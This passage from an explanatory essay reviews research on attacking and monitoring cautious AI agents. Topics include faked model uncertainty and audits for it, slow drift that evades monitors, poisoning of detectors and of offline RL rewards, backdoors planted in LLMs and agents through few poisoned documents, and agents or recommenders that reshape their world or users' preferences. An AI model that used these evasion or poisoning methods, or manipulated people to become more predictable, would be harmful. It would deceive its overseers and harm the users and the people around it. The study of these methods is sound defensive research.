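where C is the number of possible answers and ε sets how strongly the model favours the correct one. For a loan that an applicant will either repay or not, ε = 0.2 gives a confidence of 60 percent. If the lender sends everyone below 70 percent to review, nearly the whole group will go there. The lender still knows what the model really predicts about them.

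The table shows four of their experiments. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Task | Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, wanting a home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Predicting high income | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 |
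| Estimating age from faces | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 |
| Classifying pictures | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 |

Accuracy hardly changed, even within the targeted groups, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would miss the attack. The attack stays hidden only because the model keeps a slight preference for the correct answer. When Rabanser and colleagues removed that preference by setting ε to zero, accuracy for the targeted loan applicants dropped from 94 to 51 percent, which an auditor would easily notice.

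Mirage differs from steering an agent through its data because it can work even when the model is thoroughly familiar with the group. The owner changes the model's uncertainty estimate without removing what the model knows. Rabanser and colleagues contrast Mirage with 2023 work by Lorenz and colleagues, in which outsiders poison the training data so that many inputs trigger a system's fallback.

### Auditing the doubt

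Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit against this abuse, called Confidential Guardian. It relies on the mismatch that Mirage creates between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 60 percent confident about a group of people but right about 94 percent of them, its reported uncertainty is not genuine.

The auditor chooses a reference set of records with known outcomes, and the lender commits to one fixed model. The lender then proves that this model produced the reported confidences. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the auditor never sees the model's parameters. The proof also covers the calibration check, which groups the predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The model passes if no gap exceeds a published limit.

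Proving that the lender ran its declared model would not be enough, because the declared model may itself contain the false doubt. Rabanser and colleagues prove that anyone can alter a standard neural network so that its confidence changes only in a chosen region.

In the loan experiment, the audit found a gap of 0.11 among predictions with about the targeted level of confidence. The gap would have been about 0.34 if the group had contained only targeted applicants. It was presumably smaller because the group also included some genuinely uncertain cases. This suggests that the audit can miss a large error about a few people when its estimates for many others are accurate, because it compares averages.

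The audit also can't detect false doubt about people who are missing from the reference set. Detection became steadily less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from that set. They also allow the institution to supply the reference data itself, which is easier but requires trusting it to choose representative records. The dishonest lender in their example could leave out the applicants it wants to deter.

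A lender could make the attack harder to detect by making it milder, but the attack would then be less useful. In the loan experiment, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the calibration error from 0.029 to 0.015, not far above the 0.009 of the model without the attack. But the model's confidence scores for targeted and other applicants then overlapped much more, so the lender could no longer separate the two groups cleanly.

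Models are often badly calibrated by accident, so failing the audit doesn't prove dishonesty. Rabanser and colleagues say that a failure should lead to further investigation. A model can also pass with a poor uncertainty estimate, because calibration alone cannot fix errors in how a model ranks its cases, as Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work. For example, a model that is right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent confidence for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show whose case needs a second look.

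The running time depends on the size of the model. The loan model took 0.42 seconds per record, so a reference set of 9,000 records would take about an hour. The face model took 333 seconds per record, so its 4,741 records would take about 18 days on the laptop that Rabanser and colleagues used. Large models would need smaller reference sets or many more computers, and a smaller set is more likely to leave out the people concerned.

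### Drift that no alarm notices

An attacker may also change things so gradually that no single step looks unusual. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested whether four simulated robots (a runner, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant") could detect that their own sensors were slowly going wrong. Each robot had a learned model that predicted its next observation, and monitors checked for unusual prediction errors. The monitors therefore measured surprise and did not measure ignorance directly.

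Every test lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong began adding an error to the robot's velocity readings. The error either grew by ε per step or rose and fell in a wave with a height of ε and a period of 100 steps. Hong tried 16 values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, and ran 80 tests for each combination of conditions.

Hong used three families of detectors. The first compared a running average of the prediction error with its normal level, the second detected unusual variance in the error, and the third checked whether the error exceeded nearly all its values from before the drift.

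Every detector had a sharp threshold for steady drift. It almost never raised an alarm when the drift rate was below the threshold and almost always did when the rate was slightly above it. The table shows the range of thresholds for the running-average detectors at different settings, and the total drift those rates would produce after 700 steps.

| Robot | Threshold rate per step | Size after 700 steps |
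|---|---|---|
| Runner | 0.0003 to 0.004 | 0.21 to 2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.007 to 0.012 | 4.9 to 8.4 |
| Walker | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.21 to 2.1 |
| Ant | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.07 to 0.7 |

A better predictive model did not lower the thresholds. The largest model for the runner had little more than half the prediction error of the smallest, but its alarms went off at the same drift rates. Hong explains that the detectors measure errors relative to their normal variation, which shrinks along with the errors. More sensitive settings did lower the thresholds, but on the walker the detectors then raised false alarms in 12 to 44 percent of tests with almost no drift.

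The thresholds probably depend on how long the tests lasted. A drift too slow to detect in 700 steps would be ten times larger after 7,000, and a monitor with a fixed baseline might then detect it. So the experiment shows how much drift can go undetected in a limited time, but not that any rate of drift would stay undetected indefinitely.

### Whether periodic drift is really invisible

Hong found that no detector caught the periodic drift on any robot or at any intensity. Hong concludes that monitors based on prediction error are fundamentally unable to detect such drift, and warns that attackers could exploit this.

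The comparison with steady drift is very uneven because, at the same ε, steady drift reaches 700 times ε by the end of the test, while periodic drift never exceeds ε. Hong supports the conclusion with an analysis of the runner at ε = 0.01, where steady drift raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times its normal level and periodic drift left it at 0.8 times that level. The difference in the size of the drifts could easily account for this result.

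Size is a less convincing explanation for why the periodic drift was hard to detect at the highest intensities. With ε = 0.5, it peaked well above the level at which the most sensitive detectors picked up steady drift on the runner, the walker and the ant, so something else may have helped to hide it. One possibility is that many of the detectors require an unusual error to last several steps in a row, and a wave interrupts the error each time it returns to zero.

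Hong's explanation is that positive and negative deviations cancel out over each cycle. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment's measure of prediction error, which is a squared distance. It is never negative, so a large error in one half of the cycle can't cancel a large error in the other. A test with periodic and steady drifts of equal size would be more informative. Until someone runs one, the safer conclusion is that these detectors miss periodic drift that stays small, and such drift may do little harm.

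### Robots that fell before the alarm

The detectors had a different weakness on the hopper, where drift of intermediate speed was the most dangerous. When the steady drift grew by 0.05 per step, the robot fell after 25 steps on average and no detector raised an alarm. According to Hong, the detectors needed about 50 steps of evidence. They reacted in time to much faster drift because it produced an unmistakable error within a few steps.

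The hopper was fragile, falling in about half the tests even with almost no drift. The walker showed the same problem to a lesser degree, and the runner and the ant did not show it at all. Still, the result is a warning about systems that stop or ask for help when their uncertainty passes a threshold, because the estimate may eventually be accurate but come too late to be useful. Hong recommends outside monitoring for such systems, but an outside monitor would also have to react within 25 steps.

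The robots' predictive models were simple, and all the tasks involved movement. The drift was also artificial, so none of the tests included an opponent who adapted to the detectors.

### A detector that keeps learning

A detector with a fixed baseline is in some ways easier to defend than one that keeps updating its baseline. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a reading differs from its baseline by more than 0.2, and someone shifts the reading by 0.1 each week. If the detector updates its baseline to the new reading every week, it will never raise an alarm, and after a year the reading will be wrong by 5.2. With a fixed baseline, it would raise an alarm in the third week.

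Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested this kind of attack on a neural network that monitors industrial equipment, using records from a small water-treatment plant built for research. The attacker controls a sensor and wants to report, for example, that a full tank is nearly empty, so that the plant keeps pumping until the tank overflows. Such a false reading would normally trigger an alarm. But the network learns from any data that did not cause an alarm, so the attacker first feeds it a series of less extreme false readings.

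The attacker knew everything about the detector, including when it would next retrain. Even so, none of the ten attacks in the records worked at full size. Kravchik and Shabtai then reduced the attacks, and four of them succeeded, at between a third and 70 percent of their original size. One of the four had needed no poisoning, because it was already too small to cross the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold stopped that attack, and giving the detector data from two more related sensors stopped the other three.

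The detector resisted better than the one in the weekly example, partly because it kept its old records when it retrained, so a large amount of genuine data diluted the false data. In tests with artificial signals, the number of false records needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the attack. The largest successful attack on a signal that ran from −1 to 1 had a size of 0.4 and took more false records than there were genuine ones. Attempts at larger attacks caused alarms, either on the false records themselves or on normal data that the detector no longer recognized as normal.

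Water levels and flows have to agree with each other, so it was also harder to train the detector to accept a false level when its inputs included the flow and the pumps. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the network's small number of parameters may be another reason, because the network couldn't learn to accept the false pattern without getting worse at predicting the true ones.

Their conclusion that such detectors cannot easily be manipulated was too broad. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), a later study of the same type of detector, reports that an attacker can use false data to compromise the detector's learning so that it misses specific attacks, without substantially affecting normal operations. An attacker who doesn't know when the detector retrains has to inject the data several times.

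A cautious agent that updates its sense of what is familiar is in a similar position to these detectors. If it judges payments only by their amount, a fraudster might get it to approve $10,000 by starting at $10 and raising the amount in small steps. This is harder if the agent also checks each payment against orders, deliveries and the requester's identity, because the fraudster then has to falsify all of these consistently. But physical laws don't tie these records together as they do water levels and flows, so a fraudster with access to several records could make them agree.

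## How much an attacker must control, and whether other agents are easier to steer

Manipulating a cautious agent through its data is a practical danger only if an attacker can control enough of that data. Even then, it is an argument against caution only if less cautious agents resist the same attacks better. Researchers have measured how much control various attacks need, but few have compared cautious agents with others, so part of the comparison has to be calculated.

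### Attacks on offline agents

In reward poisoning, the attacker changes only the recorded rewards. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who has the whole dataset but doesn't know which algorithm the victim will use. To plan the attack without that knowledge, they assumed that the victim would be pessimistic. A pessimistic algorithm should learn nearly the best policy that the data cover, so the attacker only has to change which covered policy looks best. The attack raises the rewards of actions that a bad policy would take and lowers the rewards of actions that good policies would take.

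The attacker's total change to the rewards was limited to the amount needed to reverse the sign of 30 percent of them. The table compares the attack with reversing a random 30 percent and with reversing every reward. An expert again scores roughly 100. A "learning history" contains everything an agent did before reaching medium skill.

| Robot and data | Victim | No attack | Random 30% reversed | Planned attack | All reversed |
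|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium and expert | TD3-BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | TD3-BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| Halfcheetah, learning history | IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker, medium | CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker, learning history | IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, learning history | CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

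The planned attack lowered the total score by about a third, and random reversal lowered it by 15 percent. A loss of a third is modest for an attacker who can alter so much of the data. On the walker's medium-skill data, which come from a single policy, even reversing every reward lowered the agent's score by only 17 percent. This fits the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that rewards have little influence when the data cover only one way of behaving.

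Pessimism therefore made the victim predictable enough to attack without knowing its algorithm, but it also limited the damage to that of the worst policy in the data. Xu and colleagues list pessimism as one of the attacker's difficulties, because the victim can always see in the data how a good policy acts. An agent that gathers its own data lacks this protection, since an attacker can mislead it into collecting only poor experience.

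A later attack, from December 2025, did more damage by concentrating its changes. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* starts from the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the value an agent predicts for an action and the value that a record of the action implies. Records with large errors influence learning most. The attacker chooses the size εᵢ of the change to each record i so as to

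maximise Σ |δᵢ| × εᵢ, with Σ εᵢ² no greater than a fixed budget

where δᵢ is the record's error. The solution makes each change proportional to the error, so a record with ten times the error gets ten times the change. This attacker needs more knowledge than the one in the 2024 study, because computing the errors requires a value model trained on the data.

All four victims were cautious agents, designed to stay close to their data. The table shows their total reward on the walker and the range of losses across seven attack settings.

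| Victim | No attack | Strongest attack | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 681 | 28–82% |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 522 | 20–83% |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 411 | 20–85% |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,197 | 14–33% |

Random noise at the strongest setting reduced CQL's reward by only 15 percent. IQL began with the lowest reward but had the highest after the strongest attack, so two agents that avoid the unfamiliar can differ greatly in how easily false data hurts them. The published scores cover only this robot.

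Attackers may not need to see the whole dataset. In Zhou and colleagues' attack on coverage, an attacker who saw only 1 percent of the walker's data still cut CQL's reward by 70 percent, compared with 86 percent for one who saw all of it. A standard anomaly detector did no better on the poisoned data than on clean data.

None of these experiments included a victim that ignores uncertainty. The attack by Zhou and colleagues hurt plain imitation about as much as it hurt CQL on all four tasks, but an extremely cautious agent also imitates its data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether an incautious agent would have done better.

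Agents that learn by trial and error have also proved vulnerable to manipulation. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that an attacker who watches such an agent's internal state and adapts can force a chosen policy in polynomial time, whereas an attacker who doesn't adapt needs exponential time. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021) describes an earlier attack on bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among a few actions. The victim's losses grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the tampering required grew only with its logarithm. Going from a thousand rounds to a million would multiply the losses by a thousand but only double the tampering. The attacker has few rewards to falsify because the learner rarely tries actions it has rated poorly.

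### Counting poisoned documents

For language models, researchers long measured how much an attacker must control as a share of the training data. A fixed share of a large model's data is an enormous amount of text, so large models seemed hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

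The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of their training text. The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

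Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, however, and the study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Later work suggests that more useful attacks need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) examines backdoors that make fine-tuned agents misuse their tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data, and backdoors became common at about 1,000.

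Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program. With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents), the largest model ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5 percent when it was a rare string of symbols. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the figure was 1.4 percent in a single run. The number of poisoned documents needed therefore depends heavily on the behaviour, the trigger and how often the attacker can try.

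Larger models were easier to poison in this experiment. With the file path as the trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7 percent at 4 billion. The later, clean stages of training hardly weakened the backdoor in the largest model. If developers use a poisoned model as the reference policy, a penalty for diverging from it should help preserve the hidden behaviour, although Hu and colleagues did not test this.

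### Getting documents into the training data

An attacker must also get the documents past the developers' filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4 percent of web pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the comments they inserted into copies of such pages, and 5.5 percent of those then passed the filters. Together, these rates imply that an attempt would succeed on about 0.13 percent of web pages, so an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set.

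Automated posting could achieve that, but the estimate is based on simulations and one openly published set of filters. Getting text into the training set also doesn't guarantee an effect. Graf and colleagues poisoned training data with text that favoured one company over its rival. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, their largest model, before fine-tuning, preferred that company in 71.5 percent of tests, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures fell to 54.0 and 51.3 percent.

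Some datasets are easier to poison. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images, would cost about $60. That share is about 40,000 images.

### When clean data strengthen the poison

The effect of poisoned examples may also depend on the clean data around them, so counting them can mislead. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. A copy trained on these lists plus 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone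 else in English.

Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. A penalty that keeps the model close to its original state favours linking German to the task, because the task is the more prominent feature. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve the task, so no German appears. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that the student shows to Michael is

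1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express how strongly the penalty resists linking German to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists give a share of 3 percent alone and 76 percent with 100,000 closely matching clean lists.

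Even with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones before it learned the habit. When general instructions replaced the clean lists, the model produced no German, so the clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues mostly tested two small models, and their regression doesn't explain why one of the models learned the habit without clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned lists.

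The result weakens the natural defence of training a test model on a suspicious batch of data and checking it for problems. A batch that passes this test may still create a backdoor when mixed with honest data. In a version with examples of cheating on tests, the share of misaligned answers under the trigger rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent when most of the data were clean.

### Three agents and the same data

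In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the cautious agent picks B, with a score of 0.4. An indifferent agent, which ignores uncertainty, picks A, with an average of 0.8. A curious agent, which adds 1/√n as a bonus instead of subtracting it, also picks A, which scores 1.3, compared with 0.6 for B and 0.65 for C.

Suppose an attacker invents records of a new action, D, each with a false reward of 1. One record is enough to make the indifferent agent choose D, because 1 is more than 0.8. The cautious agent scores D at 0 after one record, 0.29 after two and 0.42 after three, so the attacker needs three records to make it choose D. The curious agent would try D even without false records, because its bonus is largest for actions it has never taken.

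| What the attacker adds | Cautious | Indifferent | Curious |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rewards of 1 for a new action | 3 records | 1 record | None needed |
| False rewards of 0 for the agent's favourite action | 29 records | 3 records | 6 records |
| True records of C | 376 records | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The second row shows a larger advantage for caution. The cautious agent's favourite, B, already has 100 records, so an attacker needs many false ones to discredit it. The other two agents rely on A, which has only four.

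The outcome then depends on whether the agent keeps learning from its own experience. If D actually gives no reward, any of the three agents will learn this soon after trying it. A false low reward is harder to correct, because an agent that avoids an action collects no new evidence about it. The indifferent agent would never try A again. The curious agent would switch to C, but after four trials C's bonus would have shrunk enough for the agent to try A again. A's true rewards would then lead it to return to choosing A.

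As the earlier example showed, an attacker can steer the cautious agent by adding true records of C or by deleting records of A and B. Repetition makes C less attractive to the curious agent by using up C's bonus.

The designer can trade one weakness for the other by changing the penalty's weight.

| Weight of the penalty | False records of D needed | Extra true records of C needed |
|---|---|---|
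| 0 | 1 | No number is enough |
| 0.8 | 2 | 687 |
| 1 | 3 | 376 |
| 3.3 | 16 | 114 |

The more cautious the agent is, the more false records an attacker needs to steer it, and the fewer repeated true ones. Lying still takes far fewer records in every row, so an attacker who can falsify data has little reason to add true records instead. But adding true records requires no secret access to the data, as with the drug company that pays for honest trials.

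The cautious agent's advantage against lies also depends on a limit on rewards. If the software accepts any number, a single record of D with a reward of 1.5 gives D a score of 0.5, and the cautious agent is fooled as quickly as the indifferent one.

### The noisy television

An attacker can exploit a weakness in curious agents without access to their data. Many of these agents earn a reward for surprise, and they can collect it indefinitely from anything that stays unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after an imagined agent that stares at static. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem appeared soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that agents be rewarded for prediction error.

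*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested how a television affected an agent that had to find a goal at the far end of a nine-room maze. Before the television was added, the agent usually learned to reach the goal every time if it had curiosity, but never found it otherwise. The researchers then added the television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually found the goal consistently.

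More experience doesn't fix this. Burda and colleagues point out that even an agent with a perfect model of the world would earn an average reward equal to the entropy of what happens next. If a television shows one of 1,024 equally likely pictures at each change of channel, every change gives the agent ten bits of surprise, however long it has been watching, while a familiar corridor gives it none.

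Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, worked out how much time an agent that seeks the most varied observations will spend in each place. If it can divide its time freely, that time is proportional to e^h, where h is the entropy, in nats, of what it sees there. If 99 rooms each always look the same and one room has a television with 100 equally likely pictures, the agent will spend about half its time in the room with the television.

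The curious agent in the table would escape the television, because it counts how often it has taken each action, so its bonus for changing the channel would shrink. If it counted pictures instead, and the television never repeated one, the bonus would stay at its maximum. An early remedy rewarded the agent only when its prediction errors shrank over time, which never happens with random static. Fickinger and colleagues note that measuring epistemic uncertainty, a more direct remedy, is still difficult with large neural networks. In a maze test in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the television did not affect an agent without a curiosity bonus, and only one of the curious designs did better than that agent.

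A cautious agent that mistakes chance for ignorance should avoid a television showing random noise, whereas a curious agent would be drawn to it. An attacker with only a screen and a place to put it could then keep the cautious agent out of an area. For example, a flickering screen in one aisle might keep the warehouse robot away, so that it takes longer routes or leaves the shelves there unserved.

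The best attack therefore depends on what the attacker can control. An attacker who can falsify rewards will find an agent that is indifferent to uncertainty the easiest to steer, and a cautious one somewhat harder. An attacker who can only add true records can steer the cautious agent but not the indifferent one. If the attacker can change only the surroundings, they can use noise to hold a curious agent in place or keep a cautious one away, but the indifferent agent has no particular reason to react.

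## Whether learning systems have been seen to make their world more predictable

A cautious agent may avoid an aisle with a flickering screen, but if it could reach the plug, it might switch the screen off instead. In the earlier warehouse robot calculation, such an agent had a reason to simplify its surroundings. Researchers have tested whether trained systems act on reasons like this in video games and in simulated recommender systems, which choose the films, posts or products each user sees. Experiments on real platforms give less direct evidence.

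### Agents rewarded for familiar states

The clearest demonstration dates from 2019. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents that earned reward only for being in states like those they had already visited. After each step, the agent receives

reward = log p(s)

where s is the new state and p(s) is the probability that the agent's model gives it. In the basic version, the model learns only from the states visited so far in the current game. The reward is therefore surprise with its sign reversed.

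Suppose the model treats each square of a Tetris board separately, and one square has been empty in 95 percent of the states so far. The agent's reward for that square is −0.05 if it stays empty and −3.00 if a block fills it. The agent does best by keeping the board nearly empty, which it can do only by completing rows, because the game keeps dropping random pieces.

The agent learned to make its world more predictable. After 3,000 rounds of training, it no longer lost games, and it played as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents that sought novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse.

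| Environment | What disturbs it | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Random pieces | To clear rows |
| Doom, a shooting game | Enemies throwing fireballs | To dodge the fireballs |
| Simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff | Its own momentum | To brace itself and stop at the edge |
| Simulated humanoid on a pedestal | Random pushes and thrown objects | To stay on the pedestal |
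| Haunted house | Pursuing enemies | To find a safe room, if it also had a bonus for exploring |

The haunted house is most similar to the warehouse calculation. The doors to the safe room moved between games, so looking for them was surprising. The agent learned to accept this early surprise to have much less later, just as the robot accepted a high penalty while it blocked the entrances. Without the exploration bonus, the agent didn't explore enough to learn that the search was worthwhile.

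Another experiment shows how an outsider could use this tendency. Berseth and colleagues put a board pattern they had chosen, a box in one case and a checkerboard in another, into the agent's memory before a game of Tetris. The agent then arranged its pieces to resemble the pattern. It was shaping its surroundings towards a state that someone else had made familiar, so the danger from the agent itself and the danger from whoever controls its data can coincide.

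### Stable and unstable worlds

The agents learned useful skills because their worlds became disordered when left alone. To measure this, Berseth and colleagues compared the variety of states visited by three agents: one that avoided surprise, one that sought novelty and one that acted at random. In Tetris, seeking novelty raised the variety by only 1.5 over random play, while avoiding surprise lowered it by 11.9. In Berzerk, an Atari game, seeking novelty raised it by 17.2 and avoiding surprise lowered it by only 2.9. Random play in Berzerk already produces little variety, so an agent that avoids surprise can do little to reduce it. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

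Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built two small worlds to compare agents that minimise surprise with agents that maximise it. In one, butterflies fly about at random. A surprise-minimising agent learned to catch them, because their movements kept changing the scene. In the other, a maze where nothing else moves, the same kind of agent stood still. A surprise-maximising agent found its way through the maze but avoided catching the butterflies, because they kept the scene varied as long as they were free.

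They then designed an agent that chooses between seeking and avoiding surprise at the start of each game. It favours whichever choice has given the higher value of

|H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of the states the agent visited and H_random is the entropy for an agent acting at random. If random play gives an entropy of 10, avoiding surprise gives 4 and seeking it gives 11, the two choices score 0.6 and 0.1, so the agent will mostly avoid surprise. In the maze, this agent consistently found the goal.

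The adaptive agent solves the problem of idleness, but its signal rewards it for controlling its surroundings, by making them either more or less predictable, whether or not anyone wants that. The butterfly result also raises a concern about the warehouse example, because the agent removed the butterflies for moving unpredictably, and most of the things that move unpredictably in a warehouse are people.

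### What surprise cannot show about ignorance

All these agents minimise surprise rather than epistemic uncertainty, so they would keep avoiding a fair coin no matter how well they understood it. An agent penalised only for epistemic uncertainty would learn that butterflies move at random and could then leave them alone.

The SMiRL model also records which states occur, but not how one state leads to another. It therefore penalizes an agent for passing through many different places, even on a route the agent knows perfectly, which helps explain why the agent stands still in a maze. A cautious agent with good records of the whole route would face very little penalty for walking it.

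The experiments therefore show that a trained system will rearrange its world if it is rewarded for sameness. They are weaker evidence about a system penalised for ignorance, because it can remove that penalty by learning. They apply best to cautious agents whose uncertainty estimate counts randomness as ignorance or stays fixed after training, because these agents cannot reduce the penalty by learning.

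Most of the agents also had no other task. When Berseth and colleagues added the reward for avoiding surprise to an ordinary task reward, the agents learned faster in Tetris, Doom and walking. But falling over or losing a game is surprising, so the two rewards seldom conflicted. The warehouse robot's case is harder because its reward leaves out something that people care about.

### A test for a hidden incentive

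A designer might hope to avoid the problem by making the system shortsighted, since simplifying the world benefits the system only later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this works. Auto-induced distributional shift means that an algorithm's own outputs change the data it later receives. This can be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if causing it would raise the system's score but training does not lead the system to do so.

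One of their tests is close to a small-scale version of the third position. A program must predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other number stops varying in the next round, so the program can make its world more predictable by deliberately guessing badly. A guess just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 in the current round and, if the other number has a variance of 1, lowers it by 1 in the next.

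In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next, so an agent trained to maximise only its immediate reward should defect every time.

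Learners given ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, even though the individual learners were as shortsighted as before. Learners that happened to cooperate, or to make the bad guess, found their task easier later, so more of them were copied.

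Some systems failed without any such selection. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, though it too was set to ignore future rewards. The agent usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperation came right after it had cooperated, when the reward was 0, and most of its defection came right after it had defected, when the reward was −0.5. As a result, it estimated cooperation to be about as good as defection.

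Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that a learner that improves its surroundings leaves the benefit to a competitor. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although populations of ten still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time when selection happened at every step.

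The remedy didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender. In the simulation, showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but its users' interests also drifted faster and further. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the remaining users were usually of a single type. The simulation was built to include these shifts, so it shows only that the training method can enlarge them. It enlarged them only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate.

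These results extend the argument about cautious agents to systems that don't plan ahead. If a company trains many versions of a cautious system and keeps those with the lowest uncertainty, it may select versions that simplify their surroundings, even if none was built to look beyond the present step.

### Russell's claim about recommenders

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known claim of this kind in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that a recommender trained to get clicks will learn to change people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict, and that this may push people towards extreme political views. The claim is true only if recommenders change what people like, the change makes people more predictable, and training favours recommenders because they make people more predictable in this way.

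Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, repeat the claim and say that simulations have shown it. They add that it is hard to check on real users, because better predictions could mean that the recommender has learned more about its users, that the users have changed on their own, or that the recommender has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

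Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) describe one of the more detailed simulations in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, and it moves towards whatever the user expects the recommender to offer. Users choose less randomly in two regions of the circle. When shown two equally common items, worth 1 and 0 to them, users pick the better one 98 percent of the time in the more predictable region and 73 percent of the time in the other.

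A shortsighted recommender and one trained to maximise engagement over the long run both concentrated users' preferences, but the long-run recommender did so much more strongly. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences. "Undisturbed" preferences are those the users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Undisturbed preferences |
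|---|---|---|---|
| Shortsighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
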